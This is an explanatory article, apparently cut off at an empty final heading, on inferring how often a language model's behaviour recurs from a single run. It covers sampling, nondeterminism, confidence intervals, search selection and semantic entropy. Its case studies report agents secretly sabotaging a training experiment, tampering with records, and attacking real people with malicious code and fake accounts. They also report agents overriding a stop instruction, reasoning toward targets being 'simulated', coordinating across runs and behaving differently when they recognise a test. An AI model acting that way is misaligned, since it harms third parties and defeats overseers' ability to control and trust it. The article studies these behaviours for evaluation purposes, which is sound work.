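# Inferring how a language model's behaviour varies across resamples from one observed episode

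## What does it mean to infer variability from one episode?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, can respond differently each time it runs on the same input. It may write different text or, if it operates tools such as a browser or an email account, take different actions. Inferring variability from one episode means estimating from a single run how the same model would behave over many runs of the same input.

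The problem arises because evaluators usually run each test only once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that most researchers who test software agents run each task once and report the share solved. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) describes the same practice in safety testing, where evaluators send each harmful request once and classify the reply as a refusal or a failure. Extra runs cost money and are sometimes impossible to obtain, as when the only evidence is a log of past customer conversations. People also read too much into single outputs. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which users stopped adjusting their instructions after one success or dropped promising instructions after one failure.

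### How chance enters

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a toy customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table shows each token's probability at three temperatures, with the scores unchanged.

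| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

In the last row, the same model denies the request about once in a thousand draws at one setting and about once in thirteen at another. Many systems also cut off the tail of the distribution before drawing, for instance by keeping only the k most probable tokens, which can make an unlikely token impossible. So any statement about how often a model does something is about the model together with its settings.

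Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a small early difference can grow. In a chat, a different token may change only the phrasing, but in an agent it may lead to a different tool call, and the agent then continues from a different result. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of coding agents often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens.

The "random" draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. If the seed, software and hardware conditions are all held fixed, a run will repeat exactly. Such a replay is useful for debugging but provides no information about variability.

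### Why temperature zero is not enough

The formula cannot take T = 0, so at that setting software picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. Nothing is drawn at random, so two runs should match, but often they don't. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 runs began to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

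The cause is rounding: computers store numbers to limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process several users' requests in a batch, and in the standard routines that order depends on the batch size. A busier server therefore produces slightly different scores, and where two tokens are nearly tied, the model picks a different one. When Thinking Machines substituted routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts came out identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports the same pattern for a widely used serving program, which produced one distinct text over 50 trials in deterministic mode and up to 18 in normal mode.

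The effect extends beyond rare ties. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, changed only the batch size for three small models running in a common 16-bit number format. The first generated token changed in 2.1% of cases, and by the twentieth token a quarter of the paired runs were producing different tokens. None diverged in 32-bit format. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (November 2026) still describes the reproducibility of greedy decoding as an assumption that fails in practice.

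If the model were run deterministically, one run would show whether a behaviour always or never occurs on a given input. But that run would describe the greedy (temperature 0) version of the model, which may behave quite differently from the one users meet. In one of the set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, a coding model solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Evaluators of commercial models often cannot choose temperature 0 anyway. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, had to run GPT-5 at temperature 1 because OpenAI's interface requires it, and according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that Anthropic model ignores the temperature setting.

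### Episodes, resamples and two kinds of rate

An episode is one complete run of a model on one input, including any tool calls and the replies from its environment. A resample is a new run from the same starting point with the same settings, differing only by chance. The behaviour rate is the probability that a specified behaviour occurs in a resample from the original input.

Suppose a user asks an agent with access to a company's staff directory and an email account to send messages that trick employees into giving up their passwords. The agent opens the directory, writes a few sentences and declines. From this one episode, an evaluator wants to know whether the agent would decline such requests 60% or 99.99% of the time. Over 10,000 requests, the agent would carry out about 4,000 phishing campaigns at the first rate and about one at the second.

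Both possibilities are realistic, at least for small models. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and had another model label each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs. That figure mixes temperatures, so it overstates variability in the sense used here. At temperature 1 alone the share was roughly 12 to 24%, and at temperature 0 it was 5 to 12%. Five runs are also too few to find rarer exceptions reliably. If an agent declines a request 99% of the time, all five runs will be refusals about 95% of the time.

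The continuation rate is the probability of the behaviour when resampling starts partway through an episode. It can differ greatly from the behaviour rate. In the Feynman test, the rate of "New York City" as the stated birthplace was 0.8% from the start. It was still 0.8% after 102 tokens, because every run had written the same words up to that point. One token later, it was either 0% or 100%, depending on the run. The behaviour rate equals the continuation rate at any later point, averaged over all the ways a run could have reached that point.

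For the phishing request, suppose that 60% of runs open with a refusal and then always decline, while the other 40% open differently and never decline. Resampling from just after "I can't help with that" will give a continuation rate of 100%, as it would for the 99.99% agent. Evidence from late in an episode can therefore be a strong indication of how that run would end but nearly worthless for estimating the behaviour rate.

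In principle, the model's probabilities determine the behaviour rate exactly, at least when the environment's replies are fixed. One could calculate the rate by multiplying the token probabilities along each possible text and adding up the products for all texts that show the behaviour. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ texts of only 20 tokens, which is far too many to enumerate, so in practice the rate has to be estimated.

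### Three targets

"How variable is the model?" can mean at least three things, and an estimate that serves for one may be useless for another.

An evaluator may want the rate of one named behaviour, such as declining, which requires a rule for deciding which episodes count. Or they may want the spread of the model's answers over different meanings, which semantic entropy measures without anyone naming a behaviour in advance. An agent that always declines, but in a hundred different wordings, has no spread in this sense. In 20 runs, one of Larsen's requests, for copyrighted content, drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones. That spread is wide, but the evaluator may need only the rate of full answers, 7 in 20.

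The probability of a rare event is formally a behaviour rate too, but estimating it is a different problem. An agent that declines 99% of the time complies a hundred times as often as one that declines 99.99% of the time, yet both have almost no spread, and most consistency scores would treat them as equal. Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers, who drew much the same distinctions about model outputs. They cared about the average output, the spread, and rare outliers that mattered disproportionately for reliability and safety.

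### Variation from other sources

A behaviour rate concerns chance on one fixed input. Evaluations usually mix this with variation of other kinds, and with one run per case they cannot separate them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses a standard identity to split the variance of test scores:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

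Two agents can each decline 80% of a set of harmful requests in different ways. The first always declines four fifths of the requests and always accepts the rest, while the second declines every request with probability 0.8. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both, but it lies entirely between requests for the first agent and entirely within them for the second. A test that runs each request once gives both the same expected score. The first agent's evaluator can fix a list of bad cases, but the second agent's evaluator has no such list, because that agent will eventually accept any request a user repeats often enough.

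Rewording the request is another source of variation, but it does not count as resampling because it changes the input, even when the meaning stays the same. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, added typos, padding and paraphrases to standard test questions and found that such changes can account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance. They ran each variant only once, so that figure includes chance variation and they treat it as an upper bound. Repeated runs make it possible to separate the effect of the prompt from chance. Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, attribute 36% of the variance in originality to the prompt and 11% to chance within a model, but for the number of ideas they attribute 4% to the prompt and 34% to chance. The ratio between the two is evidently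 not fixed, so sensitivity to wording is a poor measure of variability under resampling.

The environment also varies, because web pages change and tools time out. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran one computer-use agent at temperature 0, using routines whose results don't depend on batching. It still succeeded in 29% of single runs but in all three runs on only 17% of tasks, and the two figures would have been equal if the runs had been identical. Runs that start from the same software state can also differ, as in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), where one task's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679. The behaviour rate can be defined to include or exclude variation in the environment. For the phishing agent, it is simplest to restore the same directory and mailbox before every resample, so that only the agent varies.

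Finally, the grader may be inconsistent. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a model grade the same recorded episodes three times. Two agents' success rates varied with standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points, about as much as in fresh runs of agents built on the same models (1.21 and 0.70). In Larsen's study, switching the judge moved one model's share of unstable requests from 32% to 27%, so some apparent variability is disagreement over what counts as declining a request.

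### What one episode leaves to work with

The evaluator of the phishing episode always has the outcome, "declined", and usually has the text, although some providers hide the model's reasoning. Token probabilities show what else the model might have written at each step, but they are not always available. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though one of them got some token probabilities from GPT-5.1.

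The remaining evidence is internal to the model, and generally only the developer can read it, or anyone running the model if its weights are public. An activation snapshot is the list of numbers that makes up the model's internal state at one layer and one token position. The snapshot at the final layer determines the next-token probabilities exactly, because the model computes them directly from it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a snapshot also carries information about a refusal hundreds of tokens later.

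To find out, researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression that estimates a quantity from snapshots of the model's activations. At the last token of the input, the model has not sampled any tokens yet, so all resamples share the same snapshot apart from rounding differences. Khatri trained probes to classify film reviews and spam. When the batch size or number format changed, 0.076% of the probes' classifications changed at that position, compared with 12.9% where the generated texts had diverged. A reading taken before generation can therefore describe how often an input leads to a behaviour, but not the chance outcome of a particular run, while later readings mix the two.

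Papers in this field often measure success by AUROC and calibration. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, so that among the cases to which a probe assigns 90%, the behaviour occurs in about 90%. A probe can do perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. If it assigns a 70% chance of refusal to every request that the agent always declines, and 65% to every request that it sometimes accepts, its AUROC for telling them apart is 1, but it is badly calibrated because the agent declines all the requests given 70%. Such a probe would be good enough for choosing which requests to run again, but it would not tell the evaluator whether the phishing agent declines 60% or 99.99% of the time. Checking a prediction of 99.99% against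 observed frequencies takes tens of thousands of runs, because only one in 10,000 should be an exception.

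## What does one observed outcome prove about how often it would recur?

Suppose an evaluator records only whether the behaviour occurred in one episode, and sets aside the text, token probabilities and activations. A yes proves only that the behaviour rate is above 0, and a no proves only that it is below 1.

### The interval from a single run

A 95% confidence interval from a single run excludes only a narrow range of rates. The standard exact method, due to Clopper and Pearson, excludes a rate only if the observed result, or one more extreme in the same direction, would have less than a 2.5% chance at that rate. If the behaviour occurs in the run, that chance is the rate p, so the method excludes only rates below 0.025 and the interval runs from 0.025 to 1. If the behaviour does not occur, the chance is 1 − p, and the interval runs from 0 to 0.975.

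Some formulas give a narrower interval, but they are unreliable at this sample size. The Wilson interval, which works well for 20 runs, is about 0.21 to 1 after one occurrence in one run. If the true rate is 0.2, the behaviour occurs in a fifth of single runs, and each time the interval excludes the true rate, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 80% of the time.

One outcome can still help to choose between two specific rates. Suppose the phishing agent that declined has a refusal rate of either 60% or 99.99%. Its refusal had a probability of 0.6 under the first rate and 0.9999 under the second, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the second by about 1.7. If the agent had carried out the request, the odds in favour of the first would have been multiplied by 0.4 / 0.0001, or 4,000. An evaluator can therefore rightly update far more on a single alarming episode than on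 a single reassuring one. But even the alarming episode leaves the compliance rate very uncertain, because it favours a rate of 100% over one of 40% by a factor of only 2.5.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. One internal research model was attacking a real target, concluded in its reasoning that the target was not simulated, and stopped. When the investigators reran the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs. They now think the good outcome in the original run may have been luck.

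### What a prior adds

Evaluators usually know something about similar tasks, and they can express it as a prior, a probability distribution over the rate before the run. A convenient choice is the beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. It works like having already seen the behaviour occur *a* times and not occur *b* times, so after one new occurrence the estimated rate is (*a* + 1) / (*a* + *b* + 1).

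Suppose that on similar tasks the behaviour rate averages 5% and is below 15% on nearly all of them. A beta distribution with a = 1 and b = 19 fits that description. One occurrence raises the estimate from 5% to 2/21, or 9.5%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 25%. One non-occurrence would instead lower the estimate from 5% to 4.8%. The interval after one occurrence is far narrower than the 2.5% to 100% obtained from that occurrence alone, and nearly all of the narrowing comes from the other tasks.

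Now suppose that the average is again 5%, but that the behaviour almost never happens on most tasks and almost always happens on a few (a = 0.05, b = 0.95). The same single occurrence raises the estimate to 52.5%. The general formula shows why. A task with rate p shows the behaviour with probability p, so the tasks that show it are disproportionately those with high rates. If m is the average rate across tasks and V is the variance of the rates, then

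expected rate after one occurrence = E[p²] / E[p] = m + V / m

The chance that an observed behaviour will recur thus depends heavily on how much the tasks differ from one another.

Using such a prior assumes that the evaluator knows V and that the new task is like a random draw from the reference tasks. The second assumption fails if the evaluator picked the task because it looked dangerous, or if the earlier results come from a different model or different settings.

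### Why more tasks do not help

An evaluator cannot learn V by running each benchmark task once, no matter how many tasks there are. If the evaluator draws a task at random and runs it once, the behaviour occurs with probability E[p] = m. Because the result is a yes or a no, m fixes its distribution, and if the runs are independent, m also fixes the distribution of the full table of results. Two benchmarks with the same average rate therefore produce statistically identical data, however different their tasks are.

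The two agents that each declined 80% of requests were one such pair. A more extreme pair is a benchmark where every task has a rate of 0.5 and another where half the tasks have a rate of 1 and the rest have a rate of 0. An observed behaviour will recur in half of resamples on the first benchmark and in all of them on the second. Running a million tasks once each would not distinguish the benchmarks, because the behaviour would appear in about half the runs on both.

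A second run of each task would. The probability that two runs of the same task agree is

A = E[p² + (1 − p)²] = m² + (1 − m)² + 2V

On the first benchmark A is 50%, so V = 0, and on the second A is 100%, so V = 0.25. The evaluator does not have to repeat every task, because repeating a random subset gives an unbiased estimate of V.

Two runs per task are enough to estimate the variance of the rates across tasks, but not their full distribution. For example, one benchmark might have half its tasks at a rate of 0.25 and half at 0.75, while another has three quarters at 0.5, an eighth at 0 and an eighth at 1. Both have an average rate of 0.5, and on both, two runs of the same task agree 62.5% of the time, but only the second has tasks on which the behaviour always or never occurs. Telling the two benchmarks apart takes four runs per task.

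This limit applies when the evaluator has only the outcomes. If the behaviour occurs in 90% of single runs on one type of request and 10% on another, the evaluator can conclude that the types have different average rates, but the same ambiguity remains within each type. Any method that trains a predictor on one outcome per task depends on information about the tasks, such as their type, because the predictor can learn only the average rate among tasks it cannot distinguish.

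### When the episode comes from a search

So far the evaluator would have reported the episode whatever its outcome. Published transcripts of misbehaviour seldom meet that condition, because somebody went looking for them. In a search of N runs, the probability of finding at least one occurrence is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a behaviour occurs in 0.3% of runs, a search of 1,000 runs will find an example about 95% of the time. A reader who treated that example as one occurrence in one run would put the rate at 2.5% or more. The right denominator is the number of runs searched, though even that can mislead. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for further incidents and found none as severe as the four incidents, which comprised seven runs. Dividing seven by 481 million would not give the behaviour's rate, because the scan covered many kinds of work and its first stage flagged only 9.2 million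 transcripts for signs of internet access.

If someone tries 100 scenarios once each and all have a rate of 10%, about ten will show the behaviour, and fresh runs of those ten will still show it only about 10% of the time. But if the rates differ between scenarios, the search favours scenarios with high rates. Fresh runs will then correctly confirm a high rate on a scenario that is not typical. The average rate of the selected scenarios will be m + V / m, where m is the mean rate across scenarios and V is the variance of those rates.

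*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a study by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues on Anthropic's alignment blog, includes frequency estimates with its case studies. The researchers wrote simulated workplaces, looked for serious misconduct by AI agents and chose the clearest transcripts to present. For most scenarios, they then collected 20 runs per model. An auditing model conducted each simulation, and GPT-5.5 classified the transcript. Their Wilson 95% intervals account for chance in the runs but not for grading mistakes. The auditing model's messages also vary between runs, so the rates include variation in the environment.

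In one scenario, an agent that has objected to a training experiment has the means to sabotage it. In the featured transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro does so secretly. It did the same in 11 of 20 runs, and in another 8 it interfered but told the team. The 95% Wilson interval for its rate of secret sabotage is 34% to 74%, so the featured outcome is not rare for this model. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in 1 of 20 runs, for an interval of 1% to 24%, and ten other models never did. But 0 in 20 is still compatible with a rate of up to 16%, so these counts do not show that Kimi K2.6 is more prone to secret sabotage than those ten.

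In another scenario, a company founder asks an agent to help conceal a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 tampered with the company's records in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, it recognised the problem and refused to send investors a misleading notice. In a third, it sent the notice but later warned the investors not to rely on it, against the founder's instructions. A reader who saw only one of these transcripts could conclude that GPT-5.5 helps conceal such payments, refuses to mislead investors, or warns them.

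Lynch and colleagues warn that they searched for failures and often tailored the details to the models they were iterating against. A low rate for another model may mean only that they did not find the version of the scenario that would trigger a failure. They consider 20 runs enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not enough to rank models. Their results also show that changing one sentence can greatly change the rate. They asked models to label transcripts of another AI refusing instructions, and varied a sentence about how the labels would be used in training. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls with one version of the sentence and in 3.3% when the consequence was reversed.

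### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do, including whether they can carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, staff discovered on 28 July 2026 that some agents in one such test had acted against real people and organisations. The agents' task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In the most severe run, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and used fake identities to push for its approval. A human reviewer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

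The test comprised 122 runs of seven models. Ten runs included unsanctioned actions, and one of those ten was by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. That is 21%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 10% to 36%.

For the most severe run alone, 1 in 43, the interval is 0.06% to 12%. Even this interval overstates what the data can show, because the calculation strictly holds only for a behaviour defined in advance. Every set of runs has a worst one, and the investigators singled this one out after reading them all.

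Both intervals also assume independent runs, but some of these runs influenced later ones. One agent left messages on a public website offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. When one run makes another more likely to go wrong, 43 runs provide less information than 43 independent ones, so the interval should be wider than 10% to 36%.

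The runs also did not all have the same input. The test used two simulated networks, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 tried to attack a forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, a separate count from the nine above. UK AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in runs with adequate instructions, so the faulty prompts do not explain everything. But the 21% is still an average over several different inputs, and the identification limit applies to it. A moderate risk in every run or a high risk under a few conditions could produce the same figure.

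The conduct also varied between runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined the other eight runs and found repeated password guessing in six and attempts to manipulate AI code reviewers in five. Estimating the rate of any one of these behaviours means working from a smaller count, which makes the relative uncertainty wider. UK AISI said it had seen a small number of events under very specific conditions and could not yet say how likely such behaviour was elsewhere.

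### Replaying the incident

The institute then reran the model, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When the record of a long task no longer fits into the model's input, an agent's software writes a summary of it. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that described the real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 edits implying or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. A simulator without internet access supplied the replies to the model's actions. For each model, they ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from 0 to 16 edits, for a total of 225.

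These replays start after the model has chosen its target and prepared the attack, so they measure how often it continues from that point, not how often a full run leads to an attack. With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 went on attacking in all 25 replays, which gives an interval of 86% to 100%. Only 1 of the 43 original runs had produced the most severe conduct. Both figures can be right, because a run may rarely reach this point but almost always continue once it does.

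An explicit instruction made a large difference. When the researchers also added a section to the summary ruling the maintainer out of scope and telling the model not to attack, Mythos 5 overrode the instruction and continued in 3 of 25 replays (12%, with an interval of 3% to 31%). They point out that such an instruction would normally come from the operator or user, not from the model's own summary.

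Järviniemi and colleagues also stopped at the same points and asked the models direct questions. With about four edits, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question. When asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

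In 25 replays with all the edits, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. As its attack went on, it said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence does not seem to explain the change. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime and judged that it counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and for a link in only one. The researchers interpret this as motivated reasoning, a tendency to reach whatever conclusion lets the model continue the task.

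### From one scenario to a hundred

Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity tasks to check whether the incident was specific to one situation. Each task started after a long series of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a party outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
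| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Mythos 5 was run five times on each of 100 scenarios and attacked in 60% of the 500 runs. If all the runs were independent draws, the interval for its attack rate on scenarios of this kind would be about 56% to 64%. If the model instead attacked every time in some scenarios and never in the others, the repetitions would add no information, and the interval would be about 50% to 70%, the same as for 100 runs. The 60% average is consistent with both cases, but comparing the five runs of each scenario can distinguish them.

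The low rates mean different things. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, and the researchers think its rate might have been higher in longer tests. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, they mostly cited a practical obstacle in their reasoning, while the other models mostly cited scope or harm. GPT-5.5's 0% is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do if an attack were easier.

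Anthropic also ran its own replays, based on the separate incidents in its September assessment. In one of those incidents, Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Making it clearer in the transcript that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

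Those last two models had rates of 1% and 0.3% in the institute's 100 scenarios. The tests counted different actions in different settings, so the results don't contradict each other. But an evaluator who saw either model attack once in Anthropic's test could not have used its rate there to predict its rate in the institute's test. The models' relative order was more consistent, as Mythos 5 was the worst in both tests.

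### Why the newer models attacked less

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute agree that newer models attack less but disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while the institute says the models may simply have been cautious because they recognised a test.

The institute's data support its concern. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Anthropic bases its case partly on a training experiment reported in its September assessment, in which adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. That is evidence that training can change a related tendency, but it does not show how much of the drop in attacks came from training. Both explanations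 could be true, and more runs of the same tests would not distinguish between them, because a model that recognises the test may do so every time.

Awareness of being tested can also raise the measured rate, because a model may attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems. The institute still advises evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence, because in the July incident Mythos 5 said its targets were simulated when they were real.

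## How is variability measured when resampling is possible?

An evaluator who can rerun the model can measure the rate of a named behaviour by running the same input n times and dividing the number of occurrences by n. Measuring how answers spread over different meanings takes more work, because it requires a rule for deciding which answers mean the same thing. Researchers judge single-episode estimates against one of these two measurements, so a flaw in the measurement can make an estimate look better or worse than it is.

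### Semantic entropy

"The capital of France is Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts with the same meaning, so counting distinct texts overstates how much a model's answers vary. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which measures variation in meaning instead, in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*, to find confabulations, their term for wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from run to run.

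1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers that entail each other. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A language model judges this in both directions, taking the question into account, because "Paris" on its own asserts nothing.
3. Estimate each group's probability. With token probabilities, add up the probabilities of the answers in the group and rescale so that the groups sum to 1. Without them, use the share of sampled answers that fall in the group, which gives the "discrete" version.
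4. Compute the entropy of the groups' probabilities p(c):

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Farquhar and colleagues give the example of asking for the target of the drug sotorasib. The correct answer is a protein variant, KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes answers G12D. Suppose that out of ten answers, six mean G12C, three mean G12D and one names some other protein. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.307 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90

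The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and ln 3, or 1.10, if the three meanings were equally common. If all ten answers were worded differently and each wording counted as a separate answer, it would be ln 10, or 2.30. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives a number that is easier to interpret. Here, e^0.90 is about 2.5, so the answers are as spread out as if there were about 2.5 equally likely meanings.

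The result depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. Kuhn and colleagues checked their grouping against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it 92.7% accurate on one dataset and 95.5% on another. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found lower agreement with a human annotator, 80 to 89% of pairs, on questions that often have several right answers. Whether two answers should count as the same sometimes depends on the purpose of the measurement. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when a television service had launched, some answers gave "1 October 1998" and others only "1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and measured uncertainty where most readers would see none.

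Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. This is evidence that semantic entropy is useful for predicting errors, but it does not show how accurately it measures the true variability of the model's answers.

### Why a small sample underestimates the spread

In the discrete version, a meaning that never appears in the sample counts as having zero probability. It adds nothing to the entropy, and the meanings that did appear take over its share. Suppose that the true probabilities in the sotorasib example are exactly 60%, 30% and 10%. The true entropy is then 0.90, but a sample of ten will miss the third meaning 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Averaged over all possible samples of ten, the estimate is 0.785, about 13% too low. For K possible meanings and n samples, the shortfall is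 roughly

(K − 1) / 2n

as long as n is large enough that most meanings appear. Doubling the sample therefore about halves the error, and questions with many possible answers suffer most. McCabe and colleagues consider a model whose second most common meaning is half as probable as the first, the third a third as probable, and so on. With only five meanings, the rarest should appear less than once in ten answers.

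The correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many species turned up only once, there are probably others that did not turn up at all. The Good–Turing formula estimates the sample's coverage as 1 − f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of meanings seen exactly once and n is the sample size. In the sotorasib example this is 1 − 1/10, or 90%, and dividing the three observed meanings by 0.9 gives an estimated 3.3 meanings in total. The correction then multiplies each observed share by 0.9 and divides the resulting entropy term by the chance that a meaning that common would appear in the sample. This gives rare meanings extra weight to account for those the sample missed, and raises the entropy estimate from 0.90 to 1.06.

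The formula fails when every answer has a different meaning, because coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate of the number of meanings, which they calculate from how strongly the answers entail one another. They tested estimates from ten samples against semantic entropy from 100. Their version had the lowest error for all five models on all four datasets. For a Mistral model on biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. However, on three questions the correction greatly exaggerated the spread because a very rare meaning happened to appear among the first ten answers.

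A better estimate of entropy does not necessarily detect mistakes better. In the same study, the estimated number of meanings alone flagged wrong answers better than any direct entropy estimate.

### Using the probabilities of the sampled answers

Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that step 3 loses information by rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. In their hypothetical example, a model is asked whose coronation a march was written for and gives five answers: George VI (in two spellings), "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and Edward VIII. These answers have a combined probability of 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in the other. Their relative shares are the same in both, so semantic entropy is the same, even though the probability left for unseen answers is 0.2 in the first scenario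 and 0.6 in the second.

Their method keeps the missing 0.2 or 0.6 and spreads it evenly over all the candidate meanings, including one for "other answers". It also splits the probability of the vague answer "queen elizabeth" between Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth. The resulting entropies are 1.83 and 2.20 bits (a bit is about 0.69 of the units used above). Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested the method on questions that asked for the briefest possible answer. With five samples per question, it predicted wrong answers better overall than seven alternatives. But the missing probability also covers other wordings of meanings already in the sample. Any particular long answer has a probability close to zero, so nearly all the probability would count as missing, and the result would depend almost entirely on the number of groups.

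Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a Bayesian method with two priors. One is over the probabilities of the meanings, and the other is over the number of meanings and is learned from a small set of other questions. Each sampled answer updates the first prior and sets a minimum probability for its meaning, which must be at least the combined probability of the distinct texts that express it. The method keeps sampling until the remaining uncertainty about the entropy falls below a chosen level, so difficult cases take more samples. On average it needed 41% fewer samples than the method of Farquhar and colleagues to detect wrong answers equally well.

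The Bayesian estimate is useful even with one sample, when the discrete estimate is always 0. If the sampled answer has a probability of 0.95 and the question has at most five possible meanings, the entropy cannot exceed 0.27. This information comes from token probabilities and other questions, not from repeated sampling.

### Simpler consistency measures

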